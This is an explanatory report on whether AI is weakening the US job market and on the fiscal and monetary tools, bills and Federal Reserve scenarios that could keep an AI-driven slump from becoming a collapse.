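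Weak hiring has many possible causes besides AI. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) cites interest rates and inflation. Uncertainty about tariffs discouraged employers in 2025, the federal government cut staff, and immigration restrictions have left fewer people to hire. The Straits Times describes young Americans as virtually locked out of the labour market, and lists uncertainty about AI alongside the war and a smaller workforce as reasons firms leave jobs unfilled. Firms that delay hiring because they don't know what AI will be able to do next year reduce employment even if they haven't automated any work.

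The best argument against blaming AI for the general weakness in the job market is that job growth picked up in 2026. Employers added fewer than 10,000 jobs a month in 2025 and nearly nine times as many in 2026, when AI was better and more firms used it. If AI had been the main cause of the weak growth in 2025, growth should have been even weaker in 2026.

AI adoption remains limited. The share of American firms that tell the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August 2026. At that rate, the share would not reach 50% until 2031. The Census Bureau's question doesn't measure how much work AI does at each firm.

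Stella Wilson, who runs AI, Work and the Economy, reads the same figures much more pessimistically. She thinks AI has been displacing work for two to four years. If she is right, her model puts 14% to 16% of the American workforce out of work by the end of 2028. Yet only eight of her 29 indicators had reached their warning levels in October, and five of those concern oil or borrowing costs. Her forecast depends on a stock market crash turning quiet displacement into permanent job losses, and data from a calm period can't confirm or refute that.

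### Four tests for 2028

Chen ends his paper with four findings that would "substantially" disconfirm his stress test if all of them held by 2028. This is roughly where they stand two years before that date.

| Finding that would count against a crisis | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pay in AI-exposed jobs keeps up with average pay | Roughly true by industry |
| New kinds of work alongside AI appear at historical rates | No official count |
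| AI cuts prices by more than it cuts pay | No sign of it in household budgets |
| Defaults and borrowing costs stay normal in exposed sectors | True of mortgages overall, doubtful for technology loans |

#### Pay

Pay in the industries where AI is expected to do the most damage has risen about as fast as pay overall. In ADP's records, the typical worker's base pay rose 3.3% in the year to November. It rose 3.2% in information, 3.3% in professional and business services and 3.5% in finance.

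These figures make the result look better than it is, though. ADP tracks people who are on a payroll now and were on one a year ago, so a product manager who lost her job and now drives for Uber drops out of the average. Industries also mix jobs that are exposed to AI with jobs that aren't. A bank, for example, employs guards as well as analysts.

Chen thinks the damage to pay was already visible by 2023. He compared 22 broad groups of occupations and found that pay grew 6.5 percentage points less between 2019 and 2023 for each one-unit increase in AI exposure. Two groups 0.4 apart on his scale would differ by 2.6 points over those four years. But pay in more exposed occupations had also lagged by 3.9 points per unit between 2015 and 2019, before generative AI existed. Chen acknowledges that the remaining 2.7 points could easily be chance in a sample of 22. A bigger problem is that the Bureau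 of Labor Statistics pools three years of surveys for its occupational pay figures, and five of the six surveys behind the 2023 numbers took place before ChatGPT came out.

#### New work

New kinds of jobs are harder to count than lost jobs, because the US government revises its list of occupations only about once a decade. The next revision is due in 2028, the same year as Chen's deadline.

The historical growth of new occupations would be hard to match. If 60% of jobs in 2018 were in occupations that didn't exist in 1940, the share of employment in new occupations grew by an average of about 0.8 percentage points a year. At that rate, seven or eight million Americans would move into new kinds of work between the end of 2022 and the end of 2028. The factory and construction jobs that data centres have created show that AI can raise demand for labour, but they are in existing occupations,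 such as electrician, and many will end when construction finishes.

#### Prices

Chen would also worry less if cheaper goods left the median household better off despite lower pay. Living costs are rising instead, but this isn't evidence of the crisis he describes, since oil has more to do with it than AI and average pay hasn't fallen in dollars. AI has become much cheaper to run, by about 30% a year in Chen's estimate, but households spend most of their money on things like housing and health care, where AI has cut few costs so far.

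Requiring all four findings together has a flaw. If AI had no effect on the economy, pay and credit would look normal, but there would be no new AI jobs and no AI-driven price cuts. Two of the four tests would therefore not rule out Chen's scenario, even though nothing had happened. Pay and credit are the more useful signs, and Chen himself says that a crisis would be under way if both went wrong at once.

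He also said that it would count against rapid displacement if fewer than 20% of firms had deployed AI through 2028. According to Census figures, more than 20% of American firms already have, though they probably use it much less heavily than he had in mind.

#### Credit

In the October figures from the website AI, Work and the Economy, mortgage arrears (1.86%) and corporate borrowing costs were both within the site's normal range. The OECD's report of strain among technology borrowers is less reassuring. The cause could be AI destroying borrowers' incomes, but it could also be heavy borrowing for data centres and high interest rates. Chen notes that private credit was fragile before AI became a concern.

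Early trouble would also be hard to see in national averages. Chen proposes tracking borrowers with excellent credit in cities with many technology and finance workers, and comparing private funds' valuations of their loans with the prices of similar publicly traded loans. Private funds typically report values 60 to 90 days late, so losses could build up for months before investors saw them. In van Geelen's story, software loans don't start to default until the third quarter of 2027, and prime borrowers in San Francisco and Seattle begin to fall behind on their mortgages while the national rate of missed payments is still within its historical range.

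## What could stop a slump from becoming a collapse, and who is preparing?

The tools that governments and central banks used to keep the slump of 2020 short would probably also work against an AI investment bust. They would work less well if machines permanently replaced workers. Officials have started to study that possibility, but few have set aside money for it.

| Tool | Investment bust | Displacement spiral | Attack or malfunction | Slow loss of wages |
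|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rate cuts | Strong | Support spending but don't bring jobs back | Weak until payments work | Very weak |
| Emergency loans to lenders | Strong | Stop panics but can't make bad loans good | Strong | No use |
| Unemployment insurance | Strong if the slump is short | Runs out too soon | Helps once payments work | Runs out too soon |
| Direct payments | Strong | Strong while they last | Help once payments work | Strong if voters can keep them going |
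| Retraining | Weak | Useful if other jobs exist | No use | Fails once machines learn the new job |
| Taxes on automation or computing | Harmful | Slow the layoffs and raise some money | No use | Raise money |
| Public ownership of AI shares | Loses value | Useful if it started early | No use | Strong if it started early |

### Interest rates and rescues

Interest rate cuts work well after a crash because firms still need the people they laid off and rehire them once cheaper borrowing revives sales. The Federal Reserve has a fair amount of room to cut. Mint's *Warsh says Fed is gaming out how AI could reshape economy* reports that the Fed raised its main rate to between 3.75% and 4% in September 2026, so it could cut by nearly four percentage points, compared with the five it cut after 2007.

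Lasting displacement is harder to treat this way. Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook explained in a February 2026 speech, *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*, that a rise in unemployment during a productivity boom "may not indicate increased slack". Slack means idle workers and equipment that extra spending could put to use.

Suppose AI has replaced thousands of insurance clerks while the rest of the economy is busy. If the central bank cuts rates, people order more houses. Builders then compete for electricians who already have plenty of work, so house prices rise and the clerks are still unemployed. The central bank would have to choose between unemployment and inflation. Cook thinks education and workforce policy may suit the problem better than rate cuts.

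Her argument applies to a boom, though, whereas spending collapses in the Citrini memo. If laid-off workers stopped buying things, the economy would have plenty of slack, and lower rates would help keep builders and car makers in business. Rate cuts could therefore prevent much of the second wave of layoffs, even if they did nothing for the people AI had replaced. That could be enough to keep a severe recession from becoming a depression.

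How much a cut helps also depends on the neutral rate, the interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. Cutting to zero puts borrowing costs three points below a neutral rate of 3%, but only one point below a neutral rate of 1%. Cook thinks heavy investment in AI may have raised the neutral rate for now, but that it could fall if well-off consumers receive a larger share of income. The central bank could then run out of room to cut rates just as displacement got worse. In November, its vice chair, Philip Jefferson, said permanently faster productivity growth could instead raise interest rates, because firms would want to borrow more to invest, according to the Associated Press' *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*.

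The Federal Reserve is currently worried about too much spending. Rugaber (2026) reports in *Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* that data centre construction has pushed up the prices of chips, electricity and copper, and that smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record. Saphir and Schneider write in *Fed's Warsh to take stock of AI revolution* that the Fed may need to slow the building boom. Higher interest rates would leave more room for cuts later, but they would also make it harder for indebted AI companies to refinance and could set off the bust.

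Emergency loans work well when a lender owns good assets but has run out of cash. In the Citrini memo, the trouble starts outside the banks, in private credit funds and life insurers. The Federal Reserve lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG in 2008, but a 2010 law bars it from designing a loan to rescue a single company. It would have to offer loans to a whole class of firms and get the Treasury's approval, as it did within weeks in 2020. Such loans can stop a panic about who holds the losses, but they can't help a homeowner whose career has ended. If enough mortgages went bad for that reason, lenders would need new capital.

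### What it would cost to replace lost pay

American unemployment insurance suits people who will soon be back at work. Most states pay it for up to 26 weeks, and many cap the weekly payment at a low level. California's limit has been $450 since 2005. The memo's product manager, who earned $180,000 a year, would get 13% of her old pay there, and probably nothing once she was driving full-time for Uber. A graduate who hasn't found a first job usually gets nothing, because benefits depend on past earnings. This gap is serious because the best evidence of jobs lost to AI concerns people in their early twenties.

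Congress usually extends benefits in a recession. After 2008 some people could claim for 99 weeks. To see what longer support would cost, suppose AI displaces ten million people who earned $80,000 on average, and none of them finds other work. Unemployment would rise to about 10%. Replacing half their pay would cost:

10 million × $40,000 = $400 billion a year

That is about 1.3% of American output, or 7% of the roughly $5.5 trillion in federal revenue. The government would also lose the taxes these people used to pay. Income tax and payroll tax (which funds Social Security and Medicare) take about $21,000 a year from a single worker on $80,000, counting the employer's share. For ten million workers, that is around $200 billion a year. This brings the total cost to $600 billion a year, or 2% of output and 11% of federal revenue.

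Higher corporate tax receipts would replace some of the lost revenue. If half of the $800 billion in lost pay became taxable profit, the 21% corporate tax would raise $84 billion, about two-fifths of the loss. The other half of the lost pay might go to customers through lower prices, or to firms building data centres. Those firms can deduct the full cost of new equipment at once, so they may owe little tax for years.

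A tax system built on wages is vulnerable when income shifts from pay to profit, because the government may collect less just as more people need help. Income and payroll taxes bring in more than four-fifths of federal revenue, and the corporate tax brings in about a tenth.

Still, the United States could afford to support ten million people for several years. The deficit would rise from just over 6% of output to a little more than 8%, well below the roughly 15% it reached in 2020. But at 25% unemployment, some 36 million more people would be out of work than today. Supporting them on the same terms would cost about $2.1 trillion a year, or 7% of today's output, before counting the taxes lost because the economy had shrunk. A government could borrow that for a year or two, but if the jobs never came back, it would have to find a permanent source of money.

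An investment bust would reduce tax revenue faster than job displacement would, because profits and capital gains fall sharply in a crash. US federal revenue fell by nearly 17% in 2009 but recovered along with the economy, which is why borrowing is a suitable way to cover the shortfall from a bust.

A universal basic income would avoid the gaps in unemployment insurance, but it would divide the money among many more people. Paying $5,000 a year to each of the 270 million Americans aged 16 and over would cost $1.35 trillion, more than three times the $400 billion above, yet a displaced worker would get an eighth as much. A universal basic income makes more sense on the slow route, where most people would need the money.

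### What surveyed economists would do

Economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues judged six policies. The most popular was retraining for unemployed people leaving jobs at high risk of automation, with 71.8% in favour and 19.9% against. Yet if AI progress was rapid, the economists expected retraining to raise labour force participation by only one percentage point in 2030, and growth by 0.2 points.

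One percentage point of labor force participation is about 2.76 million people, but that would offset less than half of the fall expected from rapid AI progress. Participation also includes people looking for work, so someone who retrains as a bookkeeper but hasn't found a job counts as a success on this measure.

Retraining could help most in a case like Anthropic's extreme scenario, by helping office workers move into fields that are short of staff. It would do little after an investment bust, when most employers have stopped hiring, and it would fail on the slow route, since machines could learn the new job too. Some firms may retrain workers without a government programme. Barr (2025), another Federal Reserve governor, cited a New York Fed survey in the speech *AI And Central Banking*. Firms in the survey planned to retrain their staff and expected few layoffs, though some had cut back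 on hiring.

The economists were less supportive of the other options. A basic income had the support of 37.4% of them, compared with 47.9% of the public, while 38.2% of the economists opposed it. They expected it to reduce participation by two points. More opposed a tax on computing (45.9%) or a job guarantee (56.8%). They expected a "Manhattan Project" for AI, costing about $120 billion a year, to raise growth by 0.2 points, the same as retraining.

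These preferences make sense for economists who expect growth to continue and most displaced workers to find other work. They are a poor guide to what those economists would want in a depression, because nobody asked them about one. The economists gave their favourite policy only a 10% chance of being adopted.

### Taxing or owning the machines

A tax on automation could slow a displacement spiral by making firms bear the cost of lost sales, as in the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas. Paying for support is a separate problem, and a small tax on AI would cover little of the cost. Dario Amodei has suggested that AI companies could pay 3% of their revenue. On today's revenue of just under $300 billion, that would raise about $9 billion, or 1.5% of the $600 billion cost. If revenue reached the $3 trillion that investors need, it would raise $90 billion. The money would grow as AI took over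 more work, but during a bust the tax would raise little and push weak companies closer to default.

A tax on company shares could raise far more. In 2021 Sam Altman proposed that large companies pay 2.5% of their market value each year, in shares, into a fund for all American adults. *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* (Mills, 2025), a self-published proposal, calls for passing such a tax in advance and switching it on only when an index of job disruption crosses a set level. If American shares are worth around $70 trillion, a 1% annual tax would bring in $700 billion, enough to cover support for the ten million. It would bring in half as much in a crash that halved share prices, so the government could rely on it if AI made shareholders rich, but not in a slump that brought share prices down.

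Public ownership has the same weakness, and it takes longer. To pay out $400 billion a year from a 4% return, a fund would need $10 trillion, five times the size of Norway's. If the government bought shares after the boom, it would pay high prices and miss the gains. A fund that started small today could grow with the industry, so it is one of the few tools suited to the slow route.

It would also give people a claim to income that doesn't depend on anybody needing their work, though a government could still reduce the payments. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half to help close a budget gap.

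*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, July 2026) works through long-term scenarios that combine faster productivity growth, inequality, job displacement and a larger share of income for capital. For each scenario, it examines federal debt, support for laid-off workers, and the taxation and ownership of capital. Elmendorf used to run the Congressional Budget Office, so the study is about as close to official planning as outside work gets, but no government has to act on it.

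### The Federal Reserve's scenarios

Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, is the most senior official to discuss an AI slump in detail. He spoke on 16 November 2026 at a conference on productivity and jobs in San Francisco. In *Opening remarks by Chairman Warsh* (Warsh, 2026), he said staff had begun to model how AI could change the economy over the next few years, and described three possibilities. He called them "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts" (quoted in EdexLive, *US Federal Reserve Chairman warns artificial intelligence boom could displace workers*).

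In the best case, workers and owners share the gains, growth stays above its long-run average and nearly everyone who wants a job has one. In the second case, growth is also high, but automation pushes unemployment up. In the third, AI disappoints investors, share prices fall, and unemployment rises more noticeably. Warsh said the economy would recover "in time", but without the productivity gains.

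He gave no probabilities or figures, and none of his three cases is a collapse. The second resembles Anthropic's extreme scenario, and the third is a temporary investment bust. He left out the two ways a bad few years could turn into something worse. Van Geelen described one, in which displacement itself cuts spending and output falls. Jason Furman fears the other, in which firms use AI instead of rehiring after a bust. The list therefore covers recessions better than depressions.

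The speech does show that the subject has reached the top of the central bank. Warsh has long been an optimist about AI, and the Associated Press noted that he spent more time on its downsides than in earlier speeches. The Turkish magazine Ekonomist reported in *Fed'den 3 aşamalı yapay zeka senaryosu* that he stressed contingency planning and said the risks could be highly disruptive. A year earlier, Barr had described two scenarios, gradual change and a revolution in work and business, and said it was hard to tell which would happen. Cook has gone further than either about the problems the central bank may be unable to fix.

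The Straits Times' *US Fed's Warsh says emerging technologies to have 'significant impact'* describes the event as the convening of a group of AI experts, which Warsh had already announced in June as one of five task forces on monetary policy. In July the Federal Reserve (2026) named the group's leaders: Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist; Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at Anthropic; and Asha Sharma, an executive at Microsoft. Their job is to study the economic effects of technologies such as AI and advise the officials who set interest rates. The task forces should recommend changes by the end of 2026, according to American Banker's *Fed announces membership of monetary policy task forces*.

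All three leaders have financial ties to the AI industry. In the U.S. Senate's *Letter to Chair Warsh on the Task Force on Productivity and Jobs* (2026), six Democratic senators asked Warsh to add people who have no such ties and represent workers. Warsh had defended his choices by saying he wanted experts who might disagree. Jones is a leading scholar of economic growth, so the group has expertise. But Andreessen expects AI to create more work than it removes, and a panel chosen to look hard for a displacement spiral would probably have included someone who thought one was possible.

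Raghuram Rajan and Karen Dynan, who have both written about what happens if AI's gains go to a few owners, lead a different task force, on the Federal Reserve's bond holdings. Their advice could matter in a financial crisis, because the central bank buys bonds when it can't cut rates any further.

### Bills and proposals

A central bank can't send people money or retrain them, so preparation for lasting displacement falls to legislatures. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make large employers tell the Labor Department how many people they had laid off and how many jobs they had decided not to fill because of AI. This would help track the hiring freezes that Xupeng Chen thinks official statistics miss, although employers would have to judge for themselves whether AI was the reason. The bill would help measure displacement,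 but it wouldn't give money to people who lost their jobs.

Bernie Sanders had introduced a more ambitious bill in March 2024 to cut the standard working week to 32 hours without a loss of pay, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. Britain has focused on skills. It set up a government unit on AI and the future of work in January 2026 and aims to give ten million workers AI training by 2030.

The AI companies have proposed more measures. In October 2025 Anthropic published policy ideas grouped by how severe the disruption might be. It suggested training grants for almost any scenario, taxes on the use of AI models if displacement was moderate, and public investment funds and a consumption tax if change was very fast. OpenAI published its own proposals in April 2026, including a public wealth fund, shifting taxes from pay towards capital, and benefits that expand automatically when displacement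 passes a set level. Governments would have to pass the laws and find the money. The companies evidently think large-scale displacement is plausible enough to plan for in public, though a generous plan also makes their products easier to accept.

Benefits that start automatically when a set trigger is reached are the best idea on either list. *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (AI Frontiers, 2026) points out that people who expect gradual change tend to argue for retraining, while those who expect mass displacement tend to argue for a basic income. Both groups could agree on a trigger without agreeing on a forecast, because the payments would never start if the gradualists were right. Tawil argues more broadly that the case for acting now doesn't depend on knowing which view is correct. A trigger would also avoid the delay of a year or more that Chen expects before new payments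 reach households. A spiral could do most of its damage in that time.

The United States already has a small automatic program of this kind. When a state's unemployment gets high enough, laid-off workers there can claim 13 or 20 extra weeks of benefits without a new vote in Congress. But the trigger relies on unemployment figures, which leave out people who have taken worse-paid work, such as a product manager now driving for Uber, and people who have given up looking. A version built for AI would have to track lost pay as well as lost jobs.
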